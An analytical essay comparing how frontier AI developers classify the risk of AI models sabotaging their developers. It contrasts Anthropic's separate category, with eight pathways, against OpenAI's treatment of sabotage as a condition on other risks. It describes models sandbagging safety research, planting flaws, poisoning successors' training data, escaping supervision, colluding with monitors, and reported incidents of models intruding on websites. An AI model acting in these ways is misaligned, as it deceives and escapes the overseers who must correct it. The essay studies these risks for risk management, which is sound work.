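# AI sabotage: a separate risk category or a factor that raises every other risk?

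## What sabotage, risk domains and safety cases are

In AI safety, sabotage means that a model uses its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of later severe harm. The concern has become more practical as AI companies use their models for more of their own work, including code, training data and safety research. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, sort severe risks into categories such as biological weapons and cyberattack, but they disagree about where sabotage fits. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gives it a separate category, while OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, treats it as a condition on its existing categories.

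The choice matters because a developer that lists a risk commits itself to describing how the harm could come about, testing for it and publishing a judgement. It makes no such commitment for unlisted risks, even those its staff take seriously.

### How a frontier safety framework works

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for finding, measuring and reducing the severe risks of its models. The first appeared in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how the law has started to build on them. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must supply a framework to the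 EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one that covers internal deployment, which is a company's use of its own models, released or not.

Biological weapons are a good running example because eleven of the twelve frameworks cover them in some form. The developer starts by naming the risk domain, a category of severe harm that it will assess separately. It also writes a threat model, a plausible account of how an AI model could lead to that harm. In the most familiar threat model, someone who lacks the expertise to make a weapon gets it from an AI model.

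The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it must add safeguards or produce a justification. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one threshold at the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use such weapons. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is giving a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools available in 2021. Under that wording, a model that only repeats what a novice could already find does not reach the threshold.

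The developer then tests the model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it could automate part of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. Such tests are often inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

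Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists safeguards such as filters that check conversations as they happen, payments to outsiders who find ways past the filters, vetting of customers exempt from the filters, and controls against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The risk that remains despite these safeguards is called the residual risk. Anthropic judged it "very low but not negligible" for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

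One way to justify a judgement like that is with a safety case. The idea comes from industries where failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* gives the standard definition: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The application and environment matter here because a model that is safe as a public chatbot may not be safe with permission to change its developer's code.

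Stelling and colleagues describe the usual forms of argument. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm. In a control argument, the developer claims that safeguards would prevent the harm even if the model were capable of it, and in an alignment argument, that the model is unlikely to attempt it. *Safety cases for frontier AI (2024)* sketches an inability argument in which the developer splits the claim into red lines and gives evidence that the model crosses none of them. For biological weapons, that evidence would be a set of tests the model fails, which supports the argument only if the model was trying to pass.

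Real frameworks are looser than this outline. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power, and total scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. So a company can list a risk domain without having a rigorous threshold for it.

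### What counts as sabotage

Anthropic's February report defines sabotage most explicitly. Under its definition, sabotage occurs when a model with "powerful affordances" inside an organisation autonomously uses them to exploit or interfere with the organisation's systems or the way people there make decisions, and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Affordances are the access, tools and permissions that people give a model in use.

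In the same report, Anthropic describes eight pathways by which sabotage could contribute to catastrophic harm. In one, a model helping researchers run safety experiments tampers with a few of them so that the results reverse. The company then trusts a safeguard that does not work, or drops one that does. In another, a model writing ordinary software for the company plants security flaws that people there are unlikely to notice and that a later model could find and use. Nobody is hurt at the time in either case, and a catastrophe would need further steps. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through any of the eight pathways.

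There is some evidence that models will do such things in artificial settings. In summer 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues reported simulations in which frontier models, acting as autonomous agents, covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to shape what happened later. The researchers deliberately made these scenarios high-stakes, so the results show that the behaviour is possible but give little idea of how common it is in everyday work.

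Three other concepts are close to sabotage, and some of the boundaries are unclear. Human misuse, in which a person has a harmful aim and the model helps, is the easiest to distinguish. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that Anthropic's policy had so far come into force mainly for misuse, whereas sabotage starts from the model's own behaviour. The two can still overlap, because a human attacker could corrupt a model's training data so that the model later commits sabotage without anyone instructing it.

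Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by a model, on a test or on assigned work. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic considers it possible that a model could do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities because humans instruct it to or because it chooses to. Sandbagging on a biology test hides an ability, but on assigned work it can be sabotage in itself. Anthropic, for example, counts persistent sandbagging on safety research as sabotage. Each instance might look like an ordinary bug or an unpromising idea, with the damage coming from many such instances together.

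Definitions of sabotage differ on whether it includes honest errors. Bowman and colleagues used the word only for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what the developer intends, and distinguished it from hallucination, the confident production of false statements. The February 2026 definition is wider. It covers cases where a model alters research results "either inadvertently or due to its pursuit of dangerous goals", and the accompanying threat model mentions innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. But Anthropic's argument that its model could not hide bad intentions from testers describes the threat as "the intentional pursuit of misaligned goals", and its overall verdict covers harm from misaligned actions. The argument therefore largely leaves out accidental sabotage, even though the definition includes it. An investigation designed to find hidden goals may miss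 a careless bug.

### Capability, propensity and affordance

Capability is what a model can do, and propensity is how likely it is to do it. For biological weapons, developers can concentrate on capability because the person asking for help supplies the intent and usually the laboratory. Sabotage involves no such person, so the model itself must be able to tamper with something important without being caught quickly, have some tendency to do so, and have access to something worth tampering with. If any of these is missing, the risk largely disappears. For example, a model that is able and inclined to sabotage its developer's code cannot plant a flaw in it if it can only answer questions in a chat window.

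Anthropic argues that serious sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people reviewed and reworked everything they produced. It would be "highly plausible" if models routinely ran large technical projects with very little oversight, as senior technical staff do, though the exact likelihood would depend on the models' goals and how closely people monitored them. The company expects a substantial part of the risk to come from internal deployment, since its own staff tend to be the first to give a new model powerful access.

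A model's propensity for sabotage can be a coherent misaligned goal, which it pursues consistently across many situations while trying to avoid discovery, or context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic was more confident that Opus 4.6 lacked a coherent misaligned goal than that it lacked context-dependent misalignment, because testers can try only a limited number of circumstances. In the accidental cases, propensity is just the rate at which a model makes damaging mistakes.

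Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its argument about capabilities on "covert capabilities", its term for a model's ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that people use to evaluate and restrain it. A model could be excellent at software and still have weak covert capabilities if it could not hide its tampering.

Most existing thresholds measure only capability. The EU's Code of Practice, as METR's survey quotes it, requires companies to define risk levels by capabilities and lets them add propensities. This works well enough for biological weapons but less well for sabotage, where the same model can be harmless or dangerous depending on its disposition and the permissions its users grant.

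### Sabotage as a domain and as a modifier

Classifying sabotage as a risk domain means giving it its own threat model, threshold and verdict, which doesn't depend on the findings in other domains. The summary table of Anthropic's February report follows this approach. It lists the risk from sabotage as "very low but not negligible", with separate verdicts for automated research and development (very low), known chemical and biological weapons (very low but not negligible) and novel ones (low, with substantial uncertainty).

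Classifying sabotage as a risk modifier means treating it as something that changes the likelihood of harm in other domains and need not cause harm directly. The developer does not reach a separate verdict on sabotage, but adjusts the thresholds, evidence or safeguards it uses for other risks. Suppose a model does badly on a test of biological weapons knowledge. If the model might be sandbagging, the developer has to show that the low score is genuine before basing an inability argument on it. If the model also helps to write the filters that block weapons requests, the developer has to check those filters for tampering. If neither check is conclusive, the developer might lower the biological threshold to leave a margin for error. Stelling and colleagues similarly list sandbagging among the ways in which advanced capabilities could undermine risk management itself.

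The two classifications can give different results when a model is strong in one respect and weak in the others. Suppose a model has no worrying ability in biology or cyberattack but writes much of its developer's code and tampers with research on its successor. A developer whose framework has a sabotage domain would see the problem straight away. If the framework treated sabotage only as a modifier of other risks, the developer might miss it, because no other domain would be close enough to its threshold for the modification to matter. With a separate domain, however, a developer could reach a reassuring conclusion about sabotage and never consider how the remaining doubt affects the biology results. A developer can use both classifications at once but must then avoid counting the same risk twice.

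### How sabotage entered the frameworks

The earliest frameworks covered elements of sabotage but did not treat it as a separate category. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked cybersecurity, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, persuasion, and "model autonomy". A model at the top level of autonomy could survive and copy itself in the wild, steal its own weights past existing security, or conduct AI research unaided. The framework put tests for deception under persuasion. In 2024, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic published the first sabotage evaluations, which directly tested the ability to undermine human oversight. In October 2025, Bowman and colleagues released a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, which found a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage. They called it a risk report rather than a safety case because it estimated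 the level of risk and did not argue that the risk was below a fixed limit. An internal team and METR each reviewed the report and endorsed its estimate, but doubted some of the reasoning and evidence.

None of the twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 survey has a domain called sabotage. The most common domains are biological weapons (in eleven frameworks), cyberattack (ten) and automated AI research (six). The closest matches to sabotage are Google DeepMind's "misalignment" and the "loss of control" category at xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Loss of control means that humans cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It is also the usual legal name for the category that includes sabotage.

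These lists change quickly. For OpenAI, the survey lists biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the whole framework after one of its models came near the "critical" threshold for cyberattack. Anthropic's entry was out of date by February 2026, when the company was reporting under a new version of its policy, which lists "high-stakes sabotage opportunities for AI models" as a category. By August it had renamed that part of its risk report "Misalignment in high-stakes settings".

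## The case for a separate category: Anthropic's sabotage threat model

Anthropic did not give sabotage its own category at first. Its 2025 policy required a case about misaligned behaviour only once a model crossed a threshold for automated AI research, roughly the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic (2026) explains in the policy's version history that it had become harder to rule out that a new model had crossed this threshold, and that doing so depended on more subjective judgements than the company liked. It therefore promised to write a sabotage report on every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

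Claude Opus 4.6 shows how fragile the old arrangement was. It did so well on most of the automated tests of research ability that they could no longer show it was below the threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, none of whom thought the model could become a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Without the promise of a separate report, whether the company had to examine sabotage at all would have depended largely on those 16 answers.

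### A threshold based on use as well as ability

Anthropic's rewritten *Responsible Scaling Policy* of February 24, 2026 made sabotage one of four categories, alongside automated research and development, the production of known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and the production of novel ones. Version 3.4 (2026), which took effect in July, kept the wording of the sabotage threshold. A model meets the threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the model could irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a global catastrophe through sabotage.

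Reliance and access depend on the people who use a model, so a company can cross this threshold by changing how it uses an existing model, without training a new one. The threshold concerns what the model could do if someone directed it towards sabotage, deliberately or by accident, so a model can meet it without showing any inclination to sabotage.

In February, Anthropic judged that some of its models, including Opus 4.6, already met the sabotage threshold. It also judged that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to automate research fully. This is a good reason to assess sabotage risk separately from research automation, since a model can damage a research team's work without being able to replace the team.

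Crossing the threshold for this separate category has fairly modest consequences, since it so far commits Anthropic more to investigating and publishing than to any particular safeguard. Anthropic recommends that any developer in this position make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage, and it believes its own February analysis did so. But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following such recommendations unilaterally. Its own plan is to use its Risk Reports to describe its models' capabilities and propensities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. For known chemical and biological weapons, by contrast, it promises to maintain or improve a specific set of protections.

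### Why cyberattack is not on the list

Anthropic deliberately keeps its list short because it expects to develop better safeguards by concentrating on a few risks than by trying to analyse many. In an appendix to the February report, it explains how it chooses them. It gives priority to threats that are highly likely and could do very great damage, and in which AI clearly adds to the danger from other technologies. It ranks kinds of attack lower if they have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is a specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. It also considers whether work on one threat would help with others, and whether a threat would give so little warning that prevention matters more than response.

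Sabotage does well on most of these tests. Anthropic puts its potential impact close to that of the other top risks, since it could make those catastrophes much more likely. The company considers such an impact at least plausible once models are about as capable as its own research scientists. It also expects early work on sabotage to give practice with problems that will arise in other categories. The historical comparison is harder to pass because Anthropic cites no precedent in its threat model, so the case has to rest on the idea that AI creates a kind of insider organisations have not faced before.

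Anthropic's four categories leave out cyberattack, a conspicuous omission given that ten of the twelve frameworks in METR's 2025 survey cover it. The appendix gives no specific reason, and mentions cyberattack only as something that the company's threat intelligence researchers monitor to develop defences. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for harms such as existential threats or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and past cyberattacks have not done damage on that scale. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also takes Anthropic to have judged that cyberattack is not catastrophic enough on its own, but finds the omission odd and thinks that the company needs to deal with the risk in practice.

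Some cyberattack risks fall under other categories. The sabotage threat model includes models that insert and exploit security flaws, and the automated research category covers rapid progress in cyberwarfare. The main omission is the ordinary case of a person using a model to break into someone else's systems. Anthropic's categories don't divide harm neatly by type, since a security flaw counts as sabotage if a model plants it on its own initiative but has no category if a human attacker uses it.

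### The eight pathways

Anthropic expects the overwhelming majority of sabotage risk to come from the eight pathways in its February report or similar ones. For each pathway, it estimates how often a model would have to misbehave and how difficult the hardest step would be. It then rates how much protection comes from the model's lack of inclination to do so and how much from monitoring. The ratings below are for Opus 4.6.

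| Pathway | Misbehaviour needed | Protection from lack of inclination | Protection from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widespread sandbagging on safety research | Frequent, simple | Strong | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Security flaws left for future models | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoned training data for future models | Moderately frequent and complex | Strong | Moderate |
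| Escape to outside computers | Rare, complex | Moderate | Moderate |
| Unauthorised operation on Anthropic's own systems | Moderately frequent, complex | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotage of research at other AI developers | Varied | Moderate | Moderate |
| Sabotage of decisions in major governments | Frequent, moderately complex | Strong | Weak |

Two pathways involve sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in safety research. One is widespread and the other is selective. Sandbagging on any one task is easy, but the widespread kind would have to happen a great many times to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic therefore relies mainly on evidence that Opus 4.6 is not inclined to misbehave so often. It considers monitoring a weak protection here because simple underperformance may leave little to detect. It also considers it a weak protection that people still take part in every critical stage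 of the research. With people involved, Anthropic thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to make a particular experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long. That is still a substantial delay, and Anthropic expects the protection to weaken as it automates more of its safety research.

Targeted sabotage needs only a few acts, but the model must find an experiment that matters, change its result and avoid the checks that researchers already use to catch honest errors. Anthropic tries to make such sabotage harder by not depending too heavily on any single result. Anthropic also believes that most of the damage would be reversible if someone noticed reasonably quickly, and that catching even a small share of attempts would prompt a search for the rest.

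A model could also help its successors. It might leave security flaws in Anthropic's software for a later model to use, or corrupt the next model's training data so that, under certain circumstances, the successor pursues a goal its predecessor chose. It would have to corrupt enough data to change the successor's behaviour, but not so much that reviewers notice. A single lapse would not corrupt enough, so Anthropic relies mainly on evidence that Opus 4.6 has no consistent goal of doing this. The corrupted successor would also have to pass later audits, which Anthropic expects to be better than today's.

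The third group concerns escape from supervision. A model might copy its weights to an outside server and pay for or steal the computing power to keep running, or it might run an unmonitored copy of itself on Anthropic's own systems for a sustained period. Anthropic was surprisingly relaxed about the outside escape. It thought that Opus 4.6 would struggle to cause irreversible harm after escaping, and that the benefit of catching a model trying to escape arguably outweighed the damage if one succeeded. However, even a failed escape could increase the risk of misuse, because the copied weights might be easier to steal. An unauthorised copy inside the company would have to operate effectively over time to be dangerous, but it would be close to valuable computing power and to the development of future models, and one successful launch could have serious consequences.

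This judgement was about Opus 4.6 and may not hold for stronger models. The August report, which covers an internal system called Model 2, makes an equivalent argument, but thezvi rejects it and sees no reason to presume that Model 2's escape would be anything other than quite bad.

The final two pathways take place outside Anthropic. At another AI developer, a Claude model could interfere with research in the same ways as at Anthropic. In a major government, it could influence important decisions by shaping the information and ideas that reach officials, which would take many small choices about what to show to whom. Anthropic believes governments account for a large majority of the risk from use outside frontier AI developers. But it can see much less of what its models do in governments, and it relies partly on governments being slow to adopt new technology.

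In its ratings, Anthropic relies on evidence about a model's inclinations when sabotage would require frequent misbehaviour. A model that misbehaved that often would need consistent bad goals, and testers should have seen some sign of them. This evidence is weaker when a few acts would be enough, because an unusual situation might trigger them in a model that normally behaves well. In those cases, the ratings depend more on how hard the sabotage would be and whether people would notice it.

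Anthropic doesn't claim that the list is complete, and wrote in February that nobody deeply understands the range of such risks. thezvi objects that if a company names eight dangers and designs its defences around them, its success against those eight is weak evidence that it can handle a danger it hasn't thought of. He also finds many of the pathways "cartoonish" because they require deliberate villainy. In the events at OpenAI that led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, most of the harm was a by-product of models pursuing other goals. These are good reasons to doubt that eight low estimates add up to a low total, but they don't justify abandoning the category, because without it a developer would have no list for critics to examine.

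### What safeguards against misuse leave out

The simplest argument for a separate category is that a model could commit sabotage without anyone asking it to. Filtering requests and vetting customers would not stop a model from tampering with an experiment while an honest employee was using it for ordinary work. Anthropic acknowledged in February that its automatic screening for misuse, such as weapons development, was not aimed at sabotage. To guard against sabotage, the company relied on internal monitoring, code review, security controls and audits that look for dangerous goals. It had no monitoring aimed at sabotage for models that outside customers used, and depended on users and researchers to report strange behaviour.

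Controls against the theft of weights can also stop a model from copying itself. Security teams that look for outside attackers and malicious employees may catch a misbehaving model too. But even good security against theft does not address most of the pathways. Anthropic noted in the change log for its May 2025 policy that its threat models for automated research mostly involved systems "engaging in autonomous internal sabotage" rather than stolen weights.

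Sabotage also becomes a risk earlier than misuse does. A novice cannot get help with a weapon from a model that only Anthropic's staff can use, unless someone steals or leaks it. Sabotage is possible as soon as those staff give the model real work, and Anthropic generally deploys its frontier models internally before releasing them. The July policy reflects this difference in its rules for updates between Risk Reports. When Anthropic publicly releases a significantly more capable model, it must publish an analysis of the model's risks, including those from chemical and biological weapons. A model that stays inside the company requires an analysis, within 30 days, only if Anthropic determines that it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier models.

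Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did not intend to release Model 2, although it appeared to be more powerful than the best public model at the time. According to thezvi, Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's test of how well a model could substitute for the company's researchers, against 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. If Anthropic assessed models only when it released them, it would never assess Model 2, even though its staff might trust the model with their most sensitive work.

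Other developers face the same problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents used inside frontier developers, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessors could study these risks without first determining what each company's models could do in biology or cyberattacks.

Assessing sabotage risk also requires different evidence than a test of biological knowledge can provide. Anthropic put Opus 4.6 in simulated situations where it could misbehave, examined its internal workings, monitored its early use and invited outside testers. This evidence can go out of date quickly, because even modest further training can change how a model behaves. Anthropic therefore expects that it will need to repeat at least part of the assessment for nearly every newly trained model before wide use.

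Anthropic's February conclusion could stop holding even if the model stayed the same. The company listed circumstances that would put the conclusion in doubt unless there was further investigation. One was models doing nearly all the work in a critical safety function, with no human expert routinely reviewing that work in enough depth. Another was a major government coming to rely heavily on an AI model for important decisions. A developer that tested only for dangerous abilities would have no reason to look for either circumstance.

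The argument for separate staff is weaker, at least in the written policy. The July policy makes one Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for implementing the whole policy, leaves the drafting of Risk Reports to internal experts, and assigns no team to this category. In practice, specialists have done much of the work. Bowman and colleagues published their pilot report on the Anthropic alignment researchers' blog, and an internal Stress-Testing Team reviewed it. Anthropic also gave that team the passages it had removed from the public version of the separate report on Opus 4.6.

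Some specialisation makes sense, because someone who can judge whether a model would help make a pathogen may not know how to look for hidden goals. The risk is that other teams stop seeing sabotage as their responsibility. thezvi suspects that the division between safety work and capability work caused much of the trouble at OpenAI, and argues that a company needs a safety department but must also treat the people who build its models as largely part of that department. On this view, a separate category should make someone clearly responsible for assessing sabotage without relieving other teams of responsibility.

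### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating has worsened over the year. In February it was "very low but not negligible". In April, the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. By August it was "low", which is worse than "very low" on Anthropic's scale.

Anthropic raised the rating to "low" out of caution "due to increased uncertainty", according to the August report as quoted by thezvi, although its supporting claims still pointed to a very low risk. The reason was not that it had found a model carrying out one of the eight pathways. Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. These explanations are consistent, since the incidents gave Anthropic reason to doubt how much of its models' behaviour it was seeing.

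In a letter, the Office of US Rep. Casar (2026) asked about three security incidents that Anthropic found when it reviewed 141,006 runs of its own models. The office also asked whether the company could now confirm that there were no others, and one question concerned a model that had tried to obtain funds. According to thezvi, the three incidents were intrusions into real websites during tests in which the models had internet access by mistake. Anthropic did not discover them until the review, which it began after the events at OpenAI.

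These failures are awkward for Anthropic because its low risk rating depends partly on the expectation that it would notice serious misbehaviour. They show that models could take consequential actions for some time without anyone at the company realising. They happened in a test environment, where oversight may have been looser than for work on Anthropic's own systems, so they don't show that its internal monitoring would miss sabotage. Even so, moving the rating from "very low" to "low" seems a fairly small adjustment.

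The August changes also show an advantage of separate verdicts. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security content, notes that the rating for known chemical and biological weapons worsened as well, after Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its filters for eleven months. A single overall rating would have hidden that the two ratings changed for unrelated reasons. One problem concerned the screening of users and the other concerned confidence in the models' behaviour, so they need different fixes.

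The incidents also complicate the decision to leave out cyberattack. Break-ins by AI models affected Anthropic's published assessment, but as evidence about misalignment. The sabotage category let the company include a cyber risk that began with the model's own behaviour.

### From sabotage to misalignment

The category's new name in the August report, "misalignment in high-stakes settings", closely matches its title in the July policy, although the threshold there still refers to sabotage. Anthropic gives little explanation in the change log, where the entry for the May version mentions only "minor terminology changes" without listing them.

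The new name is broader because a model can be misaligned before it sabotages anything. The August report, as thezvi relays it, defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation inside a model. The computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave). This applies even if nobody can observe the computation. Under this definition, a model that schemes internally and then gives an innocent-looking answer is misaligned.

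The broader name suits some of the pathways better. A model that copies itself to an outside server has escaped supervision, but it has not necessarily sabotaged its developer's work. Anthropic also reworded several pathways. For example, "targeted sabotage" of safety research became "targeted undermining". The list of pathways and the central threat stayed much the same.

The category has become narrower in one respect. The February definition covered accidental sabotage, although the accompanying argument was mostly about bad intentions. The August version removes this mismatch by excluding sloppy code and honest mistakes.

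thezvi objects that the events at OpenAI were largely of the excluded kind, and included accidental corruption of the process used to train models. The blogger also passes on a point from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, who observes that a well-meaning model could be careless in setting up other AI agents or training a new model, and so create a misaligned system without being misaligned itself. Anthropic can reasonably treat that as a failure of competence, which calls for different tests from those that look for hidden goals. But a careless error in safety research could mislead the company as badly as a deliberate one, and it no longer has an obvious place among the four categories.

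## The case for a condition on other categories: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers much of the same behaviour without giving it a separate category or verdict. Evidence that a model can deceive its overseers or sabotage safeguards mainly changes what OpenAI has to show about other risks.

OpenAI groups those other risks into three Tracked Categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). It tests its models and prepares safeguards for each category, using two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at Critical creates a new kind of route to severe harm, and OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the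 model.

A second list, the Research Categories, covers five areas that OpenAI studies but does not track in this way: sandbagging, undermining safeguards, long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and adaptation, and nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI lists some abilities here because they need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others because they "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could weaken the safeguards that OpenAI relies on in the Tracked Categories. OpenAI doesn't say which reason applies to which ability, though the second seems to fit sandbagging and undermining safeguards best. That reason is the main argument for treating sabotage as a risk modifier.

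OpenAI's idea of undermining safeguards is narrower than Anthropic's idea of sabotage. It covers a model that acts against the safeguards placed on it, for example by deceiving people, colluding with the models that supervise it or planting flaws in safeguard code. It does not obviously cover skewing the advice that officials receive, which is one of Anthropic's eight pathways.

### The five criteria

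A risk must meet five criteria to become a Tracked Category. OpenAI says that the Research Categories do not meet them, but does not assess those categories criterion by criterion. The last two columns below are therefore an outside reading of how the criteria apply.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Undermining safeguards | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal route to severe harm | Yes, through another risk | Yes, through another risk |
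| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | Partly | Doubtful |
| Severe | A plausible threat model within the area that ends in severe harm | Not alone | Not alone |
| Net new | An outcome impossible with the tools of 2021, at least at that scale or cost or by that actor | Probably | Probably |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure could remedy | Usually not | Usually not |

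Severity is the hardest criterion for both abilities to meet. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Switching off a monitor or deliberately doing badly on a virology test doesn't cause harm on that scale by itself. The severe harm would have to come from something that follows, such as a biological attack, and OpenAI already has a category for that.

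Whether sabotage can be measured is harder to judge, and the answer has probably changed since 2025. Testers can give a model a task that requires getting past a monitor and count how often it succeeds. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation for that model, reports that the model can evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks, so people are already measuring the ability in some form. But OpenAI's definition includes propensity as well as ability, and a success rate on a set task is weak evidence of how often a model would try to evade monitors in ordinary work. Sandbagging is even harder to measure, because a model that hides its abilities might also hide the signs that a sandbagging test looks for.

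Both abilities probably count as net new. A disgruntled engineer could have sabotaged a safety system in 2021, but no AI model could have, and OpenAI's wording allows for a new kind of actor. The final criterion rules both out in most cases, because a company that finds a planted flaw can repair it, and one that suspects sandbagging can test again. An exception would be when a developer discovers the problem only after publishing a model's weights, which it cannot take back.

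On a strict reading of its criteria, OpenAI has good grounds for keeping both off its main list. But it doesn't seem to apply the criteria so strictly to AI self-improvement. It describes the danger of self-improvement as new capabilities and risks emerging faster than its oversight can handle, which is also an indirect harm. OpenAI put self-improvement on the main list because it saw a distinct risk that was plausible, net new and potentially irremediable, and because it had separate tests for it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Tracked Categories as areas with mature evaluations. If an indirect harm can qualify self-improvement for tracking, the main obstacles to tracking the undermining of safeguards are immature tests and threat models, which further research could remedy.

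### How the rules work

For each Research Category, OpenAI lists a "potential response", which is weaker language than it uses for the Tracked Categories.

For sandbagging, testers should either get the model to show its real ability or use a conservative upper bound on what it would have scored if it had tried. Suppose a model scores 40% on a biology test where 60% would point to High, and testers suspect that it is holding back. If they cannot get a genuine score but estimate that it could be as high as 65%, OpenAI should treat the model as High. The rule applies whether or not the model has already reached High in any category. It could hardly work if it were limited to High models, because sandbagging distorts the tests that OpenAI uses to decide whether a model is High.

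OpenAI acknowledges that any single round of testing gives only a lower bound on a model's abilities. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, objects that the purpose of such tests is to find an upper bound, and that OpenAI could get one by adding a safety buffer to the results. The sandbagging rule includes something like a buffer, but only for models that testers have reason to suspect.

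The rule on undermining safeguards applies only to models that have reached High or Critical in at least one Tracked Category. For these models, OpenAI's case for its safeguards must hold up despite any ability or propensity to undermine them that testers have discovered. For example, OpenAI might rely on a second model to watch a biologically capable one for dangerous answers. If testers found that the two could collude, OpenAI would have to show that its protections worked anyway, perhaps because people also reviewed a sample of the answers. The rule can't help with tampering that nobody has discovered.

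Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough to bring about a High-level threat such as a cyberattack. If a model has this ability and has also reached High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI would require a safeguards report about misalignment. The reasoning is that if a model has dangerous knowledge of biology but little autonomy, a person still has to carry out the attack, so safeguards against misuse cover most of the danger. Those safeguards no longer cover most of it once the model can act alone.

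A safeguards report identifies the ways in which severe harm could occur in a particular deployment, gives evidence that the safeguards work, and assesses the residual risk. For misalignment, OpenAI suggests five claims that such a report could make:

- The model cannot carry out the harmful task autonomously.
- It applies human values consistently, even in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
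- People and other AI systems would detect and stop a harmful action.
- It lacks the access it would need.

OpenAI has to support at least one of these for each known route to harm.

OpenAI would respond differently to autonomous replication and adaptation, by making it a Tracked Category. A model has this ability if it can survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm. The definition requires that the model cause the harm without using abilities that OpenAI tracks elsewhere, so the danger doesn't depend on another category. OpenAI's willingness to add a category for an ability that could cause severe harm by itself suggests that its plan for sandbagging and undermining safeguards, which is to use them to adjust its judgements about existing categories, is a deliberate choice.

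The condition that a model be High or Critical in another category excludes fewer models than it seems to. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company was already treating that coding model and others in the GPT-5 series as High for biology. Any of those models would therefore meet the condition in the rules on undermining safeguards and long-range autonomy, regardless of its hacking ability. This makes the rules more protective, but the condition then does little to separate models that need extra scrutiny from those that don't.

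### The advantages of a condition

Treating sabotage as a condition on other categories avoids counting the same harm twice. Suppose a company estimates a 2 in 10,000 chance that a model will contribute to a biological attack, and half of that chance comes from cases in which the model has tampered with the company's filters. If the company counts those cases again under sabotage and adds the two figures, it gets 3 in 10,000 when the real risk is still 2 in 10,000. If sabotage is a condition, the company counts those cases only in its biological estimate. OpenAI doesn't publish estimates of this kind, but double counting can also affect verbal ratings such as "low".

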